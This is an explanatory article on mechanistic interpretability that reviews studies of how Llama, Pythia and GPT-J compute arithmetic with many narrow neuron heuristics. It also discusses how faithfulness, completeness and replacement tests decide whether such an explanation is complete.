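# What counts as a complete mechanistic explanation of a network that computes with many narrow heuristics

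## What does it mean for a network to compute with many narrow heuristics?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs, in terms of the parts inside it. Training produces billions of numerical settings but no description of the method they carry out, so researchers have to work out the method by measuring and altering the network's internal values. For a few small networks, they have recovered a procedure that fits on a page. Results for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are messier. On some tasks, the leading account is that the network uses many narrow rules instead of a single procedure. Each rule raises the scores of some possible answers, and the right answer wins because it has the highest total. Such a rule is called a heuristic, and a mechanism made of many of them is called a bag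 of heuristics.

Arithmetic is the best-documented case, and it is convenient to study because anyone can check the answers and everybody knows a general method to compare against. If a network adds numbers by carrying, a researcher who has found the carrying has an obvious place to stop. It is harder to know when to stop if the network uses thousands of rules that overlap, misfire and differ from one operation to the next, and people who accept the same measurements can still disagree about whether the explanation is complete.

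### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text such as words, parts of words, punctuation marks and numbers. Meta's openly released Llama 3 models have a separate token for every whole number below 1,000, so "226" enters the network as one token rather than three digits. The model predicts the next token, so given "226 - 68 =", it should predict "158".

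Inside the network each token becomes a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and the vector passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama 3 8B, where 8B stands for eight billion adjustable numbers). Each layer adds two things to the vector. Its attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text, which is how facts about "226" and "68" reach the position of the equals sign. Its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. An MLP consists of neurons, and its output is a plain sum over them (leaving out constant terms):

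$$\text{output} = \sum_n h_n v_n$$

Here $h_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$, a number that depends on the input, and $v_n$ is a vector that is fixed after training. So each neuron has a condition, the inputs on which its activation is large, and a contribution, the vector it adds when the condition holds.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and then into probabilities. The token with the highest logit is the answer. Since contributions to this vector add up across layers, a researcher can convert a single neuron's vector into logits in the same way and list the tokens whose logits it raises most, a technique called the "logit lens". The list can mislead for neurons in earlier layers, because later layers may still transform what those neurons added.

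A circuit is a subset of these components proposed to carry out a given task. Researchers support such proposals with two kinds of intervention. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and saves the internal values, then runs it on "226 - 68 =" and overwrites one component's value with the saved one. If the probability of 158 drops and that of 38 rises, the component carries information that distinguishes the two problems. The researcher can also do the reverse, pasting a value from the "226 - 68 =" run into the "21 + 17 =" run to see how far the answer 158 comes back. In ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. Using the average, called mean ablation, has the advantage that the rest of the network keeps receiving values of a typical size.

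Ablating everything outside a circuit shows whether the circuit can perform the task by itself. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that survives this ablation. Ablating only the circuit shows whether the rest of the model can perform the task without it. If it can't, researchers call the circuit complete. A circuit can be complete in this sense, with every component that matters included, even if nobody knows what those components do.

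*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that single neurons can be a sensible unit of analysis. Interpretability researchers have often doubted this, since a network may spread one concept over many neurons. On a test in which the model has to match a verb to its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"), about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect scores on both faithfulness and circuit completeness. Grammar is a different task from subtraction, but the result suggests that a neuron-by-neuron account may be possible.

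### A stored table, an algorithm and a bag

A crude way to do arithmetic is to store a table of answers. With operands from 0 to 300, there are 301 × 301 = 90,601 additions, and a network with enough capacity could in principle store an entry for each. Each entry covers only one problem, so a table that contains 226 + 68 but not 227 + 68 can't be used to answer the second.

A general algorithm applies the same few steps to every input. The schoolbook method of addition, for example, adds digits column by column and carries a one whenever a column exceeds nine. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found these steps divided among the parts of small two-layer networks. The first layer mostly adds the digits that share a position, the attention in the second layer determines which positions need a carried one, and the final MLP adds it. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction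 in Transformers* (2024) describes 46 small networks that add and subtract numbers with 5 to 15 digits, many with above 99.999% accuracy, and gives causal evidence that they implement exact digit-by-digit procedures. Early versions failed on long cascades of carries, where a change in the last column can alter the first, but adding more such cases to the training data eliminated the failures.

An algorithm need not resemble anything from school. Small transformers (the type of network that language models use) can learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, by a method that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains geometrically. The network places the numbers around a circle and turns the addition of numbers into the addition of angles. A single circle gives a blurred result: if the right answer is 13, then 12 and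 14 score highly as well. So the network does the same thing on several circles that turn at different speeds, and adds up the scores. For a clock with $p$ hours and speeds $k$, the score of a candidate $c$ is roughly

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

Every term reaches its maximum at the correct $c$. The near-misses differ from one speed to another, so they don't pile up.

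A bag of heuristics lies somewhere between the table and these algorithms. Each rule covers many problems, so the network needs far fewer rules than a table has entries. But a typical rule doesn't single out an answer, no master rule generates the others, and the right answer isn't guaranteed to get the highest total score on every input. The rules in a bag add votes (the amounts by which they raise the scores of answers), but so do the circles in the clock method, where one short formula produces all the votes. Adding votes is therefore not enough to make something a bag of heuristics, and a researcher who finds many neurons that each raise the scores of some set of answers still has to check whether a formula produces those votes.

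### How the votes combine on "226 - 68 ="

The main evidence that language models do arithmetic this way comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2025), which uses "226 - 68 =" as its running example. In Llama 3 8B, neuron 12439 of layer 24 becomes strongly active on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it therefore raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, along with those of 30 wrong answers.

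Two invented rules show how further votes could single out one answer. Suppose that one rule is active when the result ends in 8, and adds one point to every number that ends in 8. Suppose that another is active when the result leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, and adds one point to every number with that remainder. Of the candidates between 150 and 180, the first rule raises 158, 168 and 178, and the second raises only 158 of those three. The rules are plausible, because the study's own illustration of this problem includes a neuron for differences that end in 8, and remainders on division by 3 are among the patterns the researchers searched for.

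| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 128 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 160 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network adds up points from each rule, and no rule eliminates a candidate. The number 128 lies well outside the range but still has two points. In this toy example, 158 leads by only one point, so removing any one rule creates a tie. Without the remainder rule, 158 ties with 168 and 178. Without the last-digit rule it ties with nine other numbers, and without the range rule it ties with 33 others below 1,000. A real network uses many more neurons, with contributions of unequal strength, so it can often lose one and still give the right answer.

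A neuron could apply a condition such as "the result lies between 150 and 180" without first receiving the exact result. A rough comparison of the two operands is enough to determine the range, and their last digits determine the last digit of the difference. According to Nikankin and colleagues, earlier parts of the network supply this information. Neurons in the first MLP respond to features of single numbers: one is active for numbers near 170 or 17, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. Attention heads then copy this information to the position of the equals sign, where later neurons combine it.

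Some of those later neurons respond to only one operand, and they often contribute features for further processing instead of promoting plausible results. The researchers call these neurons indirect heuristics and reserve the term direct heuristic for a neuron that responds to both operands together and promotes the matching results. The condition for every direct heuristic therefore includes part of the subtraction, and a list of these conditions doesn't explain how the network determines whether they hold.

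### What Nikankin and colleagues measured

The study covers Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None of them received extra training on arithmetic for the study. Every prompt consists of four tokens (a number, one of the four basic operators, another number, and an equals sign), with no worked examples. The operands and the result must each be a single token, which allows numbers up to 1,000 for the Llama models and up to 520 for the other two. However, the operands range only from 0 to 300 unless the study specifies otherwise. Division means integer division, so 45 ÷ 4 gives 11.

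To find and test the circuit, the researchers used only prompts that the model answers correctly, with 100 per operator for the search and another 100 per operator for the evaluation. This is common practice, since wrong answers would add noise to a search for the mechanism that produces right ones. The filter excludes few problems for Llama 3 8B, which gets 95% right. But Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J get only 43% and 37% right overall, and 4% and 9% on subtraction, respectively, so any mechanism the study finds in those two models produces only a minority of their answers.

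The patching experiments go component by component. Write $r$ for the right answer to the original prompt and $r'$ for the answer to the prompt that supplies the replacement value, and let $P$ and $P^*$ be the model's probabilities before and after the swap. The effect of a component is then

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right] - 1$$

which grows when the swap makes $r'$ more likely or $r$ less likely. In Llama 3 8B most attention heads had hardly any effect. The exceptions include one head that copies from the first operand to the final position, one that copies from the operator and one that copies from the second operand. Addition, subtraction and division need six heads each, while multiplication needs 20. The researchers also trained simple classifiers, known as linear probes, to read the right answer off the internal vectors. These succeeded only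 at the final position and only from layer 16 onwards, which points to the MLPs in the second half of the network as the place where the answer takes shape.

When everything outside this circuit was mean-ablated, its average faithfulness was 0.96, on a scale from 0 for the fully ablated model to 1 for the intact one. This measure uses the logit of the right answer relative to the highest logit, not the share of problems the circuit gets right. The circuit at this stage excludes nearly all of the attention heads but still contains every MLP in the network, so the score is not yet evidence about heuristics.

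The researchers next ranked the MLP neurons in each of the later layers by their patching effect and ablated the low-ranking ones. They found that about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, are enough for high faithfulness, which comes to 3,200 neurons per operator across 16 layers. The four operators' sets overlap only in part. On average, the neurons that two operators share make up 54% of their combined set, so the researchers treat arithmetic as four circuits from here on.

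### From neurons to rules

To find out what the 3,200 neurons do, the researchers plotted activations against the two operands, looked for patterns by eye, and listed the types of heuristic they found. A range rule applies when an operand or the result falls within an interval. A modulo rule applies when one of them leaves a certain remainder. A pattern rule applies to certain digits, such as a 5 in the tens place of the result. Another rule applies when the operands are identical, and a type found only in division promotes two to four unrelated results. Some neurons show very clear patterns. One in layer 31 promotes 254, 255, 253 and 256 most strongly. One in layer 30 is active on subtractions with two equal operands and promotes 0 most strongly.

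An automatic procedure then compared every neuron with every rule. It counted the prompts that satisfy the rule ($k$), then took the $k$ prompts on which the neuron was most active. (For direct heuristics, it ranked prompts by the neuron's activation multiplied by how strongly the neuron's vector favours the prompt's right answer.) The score was the share of these $k$ prompts that satisfy the rule, and a neuron scoring at least 0.6 counted as implementing it. One neuron could match several rules. By this criterion, 91% of the top neurons for each operator matched at least one rule, leaving nearly 300 per operator unlabelled. The researchers looked at neurons from this unlabelled group and found no clear pattern.

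The strength of the 91% figure as evidence depends on the threshold. At a score of 0.6, four in ten of the prompts that most activate a neuron break the rule that supposedly describes it. The threshold is also much harder to reach for some rules than for others. A neuron with no pattern would score, on average, the share of prompts that satisfy the rule, which is about 0.5 for "the first operand is even" and about 0.1 for "the sum ends in 8". So 0.6 is strong evidence of a last-digit rule but considerably weaker evidence of a parity rule. Nikankin and colleagues had no independent record of what each neuron implements, and they chose the threshold by estimating by hand how many false matches and misses each value would produce.

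They acknowledge a deeper limit, which is that people chose the types. A rule gets onto the list because someone recognised it in a plot, so the unlabelled neurons may implement rules that nobody thought of, and the labelled ones may do something that only resembles the label. They also note that all four models receive several digits as one token, whereas schoolbook arithmetic needs separate digits. A model that takes in one digit at a time might compute differently.

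### What happens when the rules go missing

Labels only describe when neurons are active. To show that the rules causally affect the model's answers, the researchers set all of the neurons for each heuristic to zero and measured accuracy on 100 prompts that satisfy its rule and 100 that don't. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over all heuristics for each operator.

| Operator | Accuracy of the intact model | Circuit faithfulness | Accuracy without one heuristic, prompts that satisfy it | Accuracy without one heuristic, other prompts |
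|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Subtraction | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Multiplication | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Division | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

Nikankin and colleagues found that removing one narrow rule lowers accuracy on the prompts that satisfy it by an average of 29 points, from a starting accuracy of 95%. That is a large effect for a single rule, and it falls mostly on those prompts. The gap between prompts that satisfy the rule and prompts that don't is 30 points for addition but only nine for multiplication, so the labels are a much poorer guide to which multiplication problems will be affected.

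The researchers offer two reasons why removing a rule doesn't reduce accuracy on the relevant prompts to zero. First, many neurons fail to respond to some of the prompts that their rule covers, so those prompts never depended on them. Second, each prompt draws on several unrelated rules, so the others can still produce the right answer when one is removed. A real bag would have a larger margin for this than the toy bag, where the margin was one point. Both reasons are plausible, but they make the account harder to refute by this method, because the bag is compatible with both a small and a large loss from removing a rule.

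The more telling experiment selects neurons based on the prompt. Given a correctly answered problem, the researchers listed the rules that its operands and result satisfy, then ablated the neurons with the highest matching scores for those rules, up to a fixed number per layer. As a control, they ablated the same number of neurons from rules the problem does not satisfy. Accuracy fell much further when they ablated the relevant neurons than in the control, in all four models, and the effect was stronger in Llama 3 70B than in Pythia-6.9B or GPT-J. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The researchers chose the neurons using only the labels and the arithmetic of the problem, so the labels contain information about which neurons a given answer depends on.

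However, all of these experiments remove neurons rather than replacing them with rules. If the list of rules is the mechanism, the model should still output 158 when each neuron's activation is replaced with the value its rule predicts. The study doesn't test this, and because the matching is loose, it is far from clear that it would work.

Nikankin and colleagues also tracked the heuristics through training in saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons builds up gradually. At each saved version, the neurons that are also in the final set account for an average of 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contribute, and the prompt-by-prompt knockout lowers accuracy in every version. On their project page, they conclude that a separate mechanism based on an algorithm is unlikely. The evidence counts against a second mechanism that runs alongside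 the heuristic neurons and could take over from them. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that these same neurons together carry out an algorithm.

### The same neurons under a different description

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) defend that possibility in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, and propose that all three models use a version of the clock method. On their account, the model represents a number $a$ as a point on a generalised helix, with one coordinate that grows linearly with $a$ and a position on each of four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Attention heads move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the final position, the MLPs that follow build the helix for $a+b$, and later MLPs turn it into logits.

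Kantamneni and Tegmark's main test is a patching experiment. When they patched GPT-J's actual internal vector for $a$ into a run on a different problem, the logit of the right answer rose by up to 8.34. It rose by up to 7.21 when they patched in the nine-parameter helix instead, and by up to 6.13 with a general-purpose statistical compression that had the same number of dimensions. So the helix keeps most of what the model uses when it adds. It does less well on other tasks, and is worse than the general-purpose compression on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer from this that number representations may have further structure that the helix misses.

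*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents the algorithmic and heuristic readings as opposing views, and they do conflict on whether a single method produces the answers. The measurements conflict less. A neuron that follows a wave of period 10 is most active at every tenth number, so the matching procedure could easily label it an "ends in 8" rule. It could also label a neuron that follows the straight-line coordinate a range rule. Nikankin and colleagues reply to an earlier proposal about periodic features that many other kinds of heuristic also take part, in all four operations. I think that nobody has shown which description of the shared neurons is right for addition, and that the heuristic account has almost no rivals for multiplication and division.

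The two studies also report different accuracies. GPT-J gets 80.5% of additions right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's data, where operands go up to 99, and 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' data, where they go up to 300. Prompt format may explain part of the gap, but because the operand ranges differ too, any account of "how GPT-J adds" has to specify its input domain, the set of problems it covers.

More recent work gives stronger evidence that the neurons matter than that their heuristic labels are correct. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and looked for neurons that rank highly in all three formats. They then kept only these shared neurons in the later MLPs, between 100 and 500 per layer, and left the attention heads and early layers untouched. This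 preserved most of the performance, and nearly all of it for addition and subtraction. Removing the shared neurons greatly reduced performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. But when they applied the matching procedure, again with a threshold of 0.6, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B received the same heuristic families in all three formats, and only 23.5% did for subtraction.

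This is less serious than it sounds, because a neuron can belong to several families, and the sets of families overlapped by an average of 0.75 (on a scale from 0 to 1) between any two formats. Still, a neuron that implements a range rule for results should ideally keep doing so when the problem reads "226 minus 68" in a sentence about apples. The instability could come from the neuron or from the loose threshold, and we can't tell which from these numbers.

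Naganna and colleagues also took problems that a model solves in one format but gets wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The result confirms that the answer passes through these neurons, but it is weak evidence about the rules, because activations from the later layers of a successful run may already contain the answer, however the model computed it. Like the original study, this one selected neurons using prompts that the model answered correctly.

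### When would the account be complete?

Suppose that all the figures for Llama 3 8B are correct: the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.96, 200 neurons per layer are sufficient, 91% of those neurons have labels, and knockouts hurt performance on the predicted problems. It still isn't clear which of these results, if any, makes the explanation complete, or whether they even measure progress towards the same thing. It helps to distinguish four demands on a complete explanation.

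One demand is that the account reproduce a stated share of what the network does, by a stated measure. Arguably that includes its mistakes, which for this model the study attributes mainly to weak support for the right answer. Another demand is compression, on the view that a list of thousands of rules with their exceptions explains little unless it is much shorter than what it describes. The account should also pass causal tests, in which changing one of its rules predicts the effect of making the matching change inside the network. Finally, it should specify the inputs for which the rules together still give the right answer the highest score, because addition has no largest problem and, as *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) argues, finite training can produce orderly local structure without any procedure that works beyond the range of the training data.

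## How much of the behaviour must an explanation capture?

Researchers usually measure how much of a behaviour an explanation captures with a faithfulness score. Nikankin and colleagues report a score of 0.96 for arithmetic in Llama 3 8B and conclude that their circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance. The formula behind the score supports a much narrower claim than "people now understand 96% of how the model does arithmetic".

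### What a score of 0.96 measures

The faithfulness of a circuit $c$ is

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, in which every component is mean-ablated. The normalised logit, $NL$, is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token. $NL(c)$ is its value when only the circuit $c$ is left intact. Subtracting $NL(\varnothing)$ removes the score that the fully ablated model would get. $NL(M)$ is always 1 because the researchers test only prompts that the model answers correctly, where the right answer has the highest logit.

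The normalised logit is a proxy for accuracy, and an invented example shows how far the two can differ. Suppose the fully ablated model has a normalised logit of 0.5. One circuit gives the right answer on 96% of prompts and does no better than the ablated model on the other 4%. Its average normalised logit is 0.98, so its faithfulness is (0.98 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.96. Another circuit gives the right answer a logit of 19.6 on every prompt and gives some wrong answer a logit of 20. Its faithfulness is also 0.96, but all of its answers are wrong. The real circuit is very unlikely to be that bad, but a bag of heuristics could realistically give a wrong answer a slightly higher logit than the right one, because almost as many heuristics promote a near-miss such as 168 as promote the right answer, 158.

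The measure also doesn't reflect the size of the lead. A circuit that has lost half of the votes for 158 still has a normalised logit of 1 as long as 158 comes first. Adding the same number to every logit also changes the ratio, even though it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For example, adding 10 to logits of 9.6 and 10 raises the ratio from 0.96 to 0.98.

The score is also limited in scope. It excludes the model's mistakes, where a bag of heuristics should differ most visibly from exact arithmetic. It averages over operators, and multiplication scores only 0.90. The researchers cut the MLPs down to about 200 neurons per layer only from layer 16 onwards. A separate test showed that 1% of the neurons in the first MLP are enough, but the researchers left the MLPs between the first and layer 16 whole, and nobody has described what they do.

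### Keeping, describing and replacing components

Three different fractions could each pass for "how much of the network researchers understand".

| Fraction | What the researcher does | Result for arithmetic in Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit faithfulness | Keeps some components, ablates the rest, and measures the behaviour that remains | 0.96 |
| Labelled share | Counts the kept components that have a description | 91% of the top neurons |
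| Replacement accuracy | Puts the descriptions in place of the components and measures the behaviour that remains | Not reported |

A circuit's faithfulness and the share of its neurons that are labelled can vary independently. The whole network is a perfectly faithful circuit of itself, even with no labels, and the labelled share can reach 100% if the labels are loose enough. Multiplying 0.96 by 0.91 gives 0.87, but this doesn't estimate anything, because the 91% counts every neuron equally. The unlabelled neurons may contribute little or much to the output, and a labelled neuron counts in full however loosely its label fits.

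Completeness requires replacement accuracy because this is the only one of the three tests in which the answer is computed from the descriptions that make up the explanation. In the other two, the original neurons still compute the answer, and their computation includes whatever the descriptions leave out.

Every description simplifies, and thousands of small errors might ruin the output even if each label is informative. That makes the standard strict, but such a failure would show that the omitted detail matters, which is what someone judging completeness wants to know. A more serious worry is that outputs can be too easy to reproduce. A pocket calculator agrees with Llama 3 8B on 95% of problems with operands up to 300, because the model is right that often. The descriptions therefore have to replace individual components inside the network, so that the remaining parts must work with the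 values the descriptions supply.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, was an early attempt at such a test. If the neuron that favours results between 150 and 180 is labelled correctly, its activation on "226 - 68 =" should be interchangeable with its activation on "300 - 130 =", since both results lie in that range. Causal scrubbing makes such swaps throughout the network at once, wherever the explanation implies they are harmless, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. The descriptions determine which activations can be swapped, but the network still computes the activations.

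The method has had limited use on large models. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that it handles every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the computation infeasible. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) objects that the method compares final outputs without directly checking that the intermediate steps match.

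### Replacing the parts of a network that solves logic problems

Palumbo and colleagues propose a set of axioms that cover both outputs and intermediate steps. They cut the network into consecutive stages and the explanation into the same number of steps. For each stage $i$, a function $\alpha_i$ translates the network's internal vector into a human-readable value, and a function $\gamma_i$ translates such a value back into a vector. Two axioms concern internal states: the values that the explanation computes should equal those that $\alpha_i$ reads off the network. The other two concern replacement. For a single stage, the requirement is

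$$\Pr_x\Big[\,t(x) = t_{>i}\big(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{<i}(x))))\big)\Big] \ge 1-\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the network, $t_{<i}$ and $t_{>i}$ are its stages before and after $i$, and $h_i$ is the matching step of the explanation. If $h_i$ replaces stage $i$ and the rest of the network runs as normal, the answer should be unchanged on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs. Each axiom has a second version in which the explanation replaces everything from the input up to stage $i$, because small errors at each step can build up.

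They tested this on a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "$x_0$ or not $x_1$", and up to five variables. The network is right on 99.76% of test formulas. On the researchers' account, the first layer collects the two terms of each clause, and the second layer evaluates the formula under assignments of true and false to the variables, out of 32 possible ones. Thirty-four neurons do this. Each responds to formulas that certain assignments make true and raises the score of "satisfiable", and one active neuron is enough to decide the answer.

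This is the closest measured case to a bag of heuristics, because many neurons with narrow conditions add their contributions to the answer. It is also an easier case than arithmetic, because there are only two possible answers and one short idea (try the assignments) covers all 34 neurons.

The researchers compared two descriptions of these neurons. The simple one lists some assignments for each neuron and predicts that the neuron is active if any of them makes the formula true. The more detailed one uses decision trees, which can also show that some assignments suppress a neuron. The table gives the upper bound of a 95% confidence interval for each error rate.

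| Test | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted pattern of active neurons differs from the real one | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| The network's answer changes when the explanation takes over up to and including these neurons | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple lists reproduce the network's answers better than the decision trees do, even though the trees describe the neurons better. A likely reason is that a flawless logic solver would agree with this network on 99.76% of formulas, so a description can match the outputs by being right about logic rather than about the network. The lists' 0.29% error rate is barely above the network's own 0.24%. Someone who looked only at outputs would choose the lists, which misstate the neurons' activity on nearly a third of formulas.

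The results also depend on $\gamma$, the translation back into vectors. The researchers counted any activation above 0.5 as active, but they gave each neuron that the explanation marked as active a value of 2. Without this amplification, the replacement changed 13.5% of answers for the simple lists and 24.9% for the decision trees. A description such as "this neuron is active when these assignments work" doesn't specify how strongly the neuron activates, and here that strength affected far more answers than the choice between the two descriptions.

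Palumbo and colleagues then applied the axioms to a network that performs modular addition by the clock method. The published explanation matched the network with no errors when they treated two internal states as the same if both had the same effect on everything downstream. When they compared the middle stage's values rounded to one decimal place, the explanation and the network disagreed on essentially every input. The share of behaviour an explanation captures is therefore well defined only after someone has decided which differences count.

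Neither Nikankin and colleagues nor Naganna and colleagues report replacement accuracy for arithmetic heuristics. The nearest result is from the rival account, where Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the representation of one operand with a fitted helix and let the network compute the rest.

In the missing experiment, a researcher would calculate each labelled neuron's average activation on prompts that satisfy its rule and its average on prompts that don't. On new prompts, they would replace the activations of all 3,200 neurons at once with whichever average applies to each, and count how often the model's answer stays the same, including when it is wrong. The answers might not stay the same, because the rules match the neurons imperfectly. If 1,000 prompts satisfy a rule and the neuron's matching score is 0.6, then 400 of them are not among the neuron's 1,000 strongest prompts, and 400 other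 prompts are. The replacement would tend to be too high on the first 400 and too low on the second. If different neurons err on different prompts, the errors may mostly cancel when the neurons' contributions are added. But if neurons with the same label miss the same prompts, the errors will accumulate, and we can't tell from the labels which will happen.

### Redundant rules

An explanation can have a perfect faithfulness score and still leave out part of the mechanism. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of the early language model GPT-2 small, and the criteria they proposed in response are still in use. The model's task was to predict the next name in a sentence. If Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, the right continuation is "Mary". The researchers proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads,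 in which "name mover" heads perform the last step by copying the right name to the output. When they ablated all of the name movers at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally did something else or contributed little took over.

Write $D$ for the average difference between the logits of the right name and the wrong one. Wang and colleagues asked three things of a circuit $C$ in a model $M$:

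- Faithfulness: $|D(M) - D(C)|$ is small, so the circuit alone does about as well as the model.
- Completeness: $|D(C \setminus K) - D(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit, so the circuit and the model still behave alike after losing the same parts.
- Minimality: for every component $v$ of the circuit, there is some subset $K$ after whose removal $v$ makes a clear difference.

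They motivate completeness with a model $M$ that contains two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer. If $C$ is one of these circuits, it is perfectly faithful. But if $K$ is all of $C$, then $C \setminus K$ is empty and performs badly, while $M \setminus K$ still contains the other circuit and performs well. The test described earlier, in which a researcher ablates the circuit and checks that the rest of the model fails, covers only the case where $K$ is the whole circuit.

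Wang and colleagues' own circuit reached a $D$ of 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the model, which makes it 87% faithful. It also looked complete when they chose $K$ at random or removed one class of heads at a time. They then added heads to $K$ one by one to make the gap as large as possible, and the worst gap was 3.09, or 87% of the model's original $D$. They could not interpret most of the sets this search found, because the sets mixed heads from several classes. A much cruder circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full one, so measuring faithfulness didn't reveal the omission.

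A bag of heuristics has two kinds of redundancy, which call for different remedies. Suppose that ten rules each give one vote to the answer 158, while other rules give the strongest rival answer six votes. Removing any one of the ten leaves 158 ahead by nine votes to six, so a researcher who measures accuracy finds no effect from any single ablation, even though these ten rules supply every vote for 158. Removing five of them together makes the rival win. Measuring the lead instead of accuracy helps in this case, because each single removal reduces the lead from four votes to three.

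Measuring the lead doesn't reveal a rule's role if other components compensate when the rule is ablated, as the backup heads did. The lead then hardly changes unless the researcher also ablates those components.

Nikankin and colleagues measured their knockouts by accuracy, so the average loss of 29 points probably understates how much the rules contribute. But one neuron can match several rules, so zeroing all the neurons for one rule also damages others, which overstates that rule's contribution. It's hard to say which effect is larger, so the 29 points are best treated as evidence that the rules matter rather than as a measurement of how much. A proper completeness test would remove the same set of rules from both the circuit and the model and compare the two. With 3,200 neurons nobody can try every set, so the test would have to search for sets whose removal affects the two differently,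 and finding none wouldn't prove that none exist.

### How the choice of test changes the score

The circuit for "Mary" and "John" originally scored 87% for faithfulness. Miller and colleagues reran the test with other reasonable settings. Some gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model does, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning that it preferred the wrong one. Scores rose when the researchers ablated individual connections instead of whole heads. Scores fell when they took replacement values from one other sentence instead of an average over many, and fell again when they ablated at every position in the sentence.

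Even the order of averaging affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 67%, but calculating the percentage for each prompt (50% and 200%) and then averaging gives 125%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method also gave the higher score on real data. Scores varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the model on average partly because overshoots and undershoots cancel out.

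Some of this sensitivity reflects ambiguity about the task. Mean ablation removes information that varies across the reference prompts and preserves what they have in common. In the arithmetic study, the average covers all four operators in equal numbers. The ablation would barely affect a component that only signals "the next token is a number", so that component needn't be in the circuit, but the head that copies the operator must be. If the average covered only additions, that head would probably drop out of the circuit too. Miller and colleagues conclude that a task has no best circuit until someone specifies the ablation, and the percentage of the behaviour that a circuit captures must also depend on that choice.

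To make scores comparable, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced *MIB*, a benchmark with fixed prompts and fixed replacement inputs. Its arithmetic task consists of additions and subtractions of numbers with up to two digits, phrased in six ways. They argue that "faithfulness" had come to cover two goals, finding components that help performance and finding everything that affects it, for better or worse. They count the arithmetic study among those that pursue the first. The second is the right goal for a complete account of a bag of heuristics, because rules that promote wrong answers are also part of the mechanism.

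Their measure for it is the circuit-model distance. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the model's connections, then

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Zero is the best score, and faithfulness above 1 counts as an error just as faithfulness below 1 does. A companion measure, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under $f$ itself, so faithfulness above 1 raises the score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of 3.20 on the companion measure for one method on the sentence task in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Averaged over sizes, that method's circuits favoured the right name more than three times as strongly as the model did, so they perform the task well but match the model's behaviour poorly.

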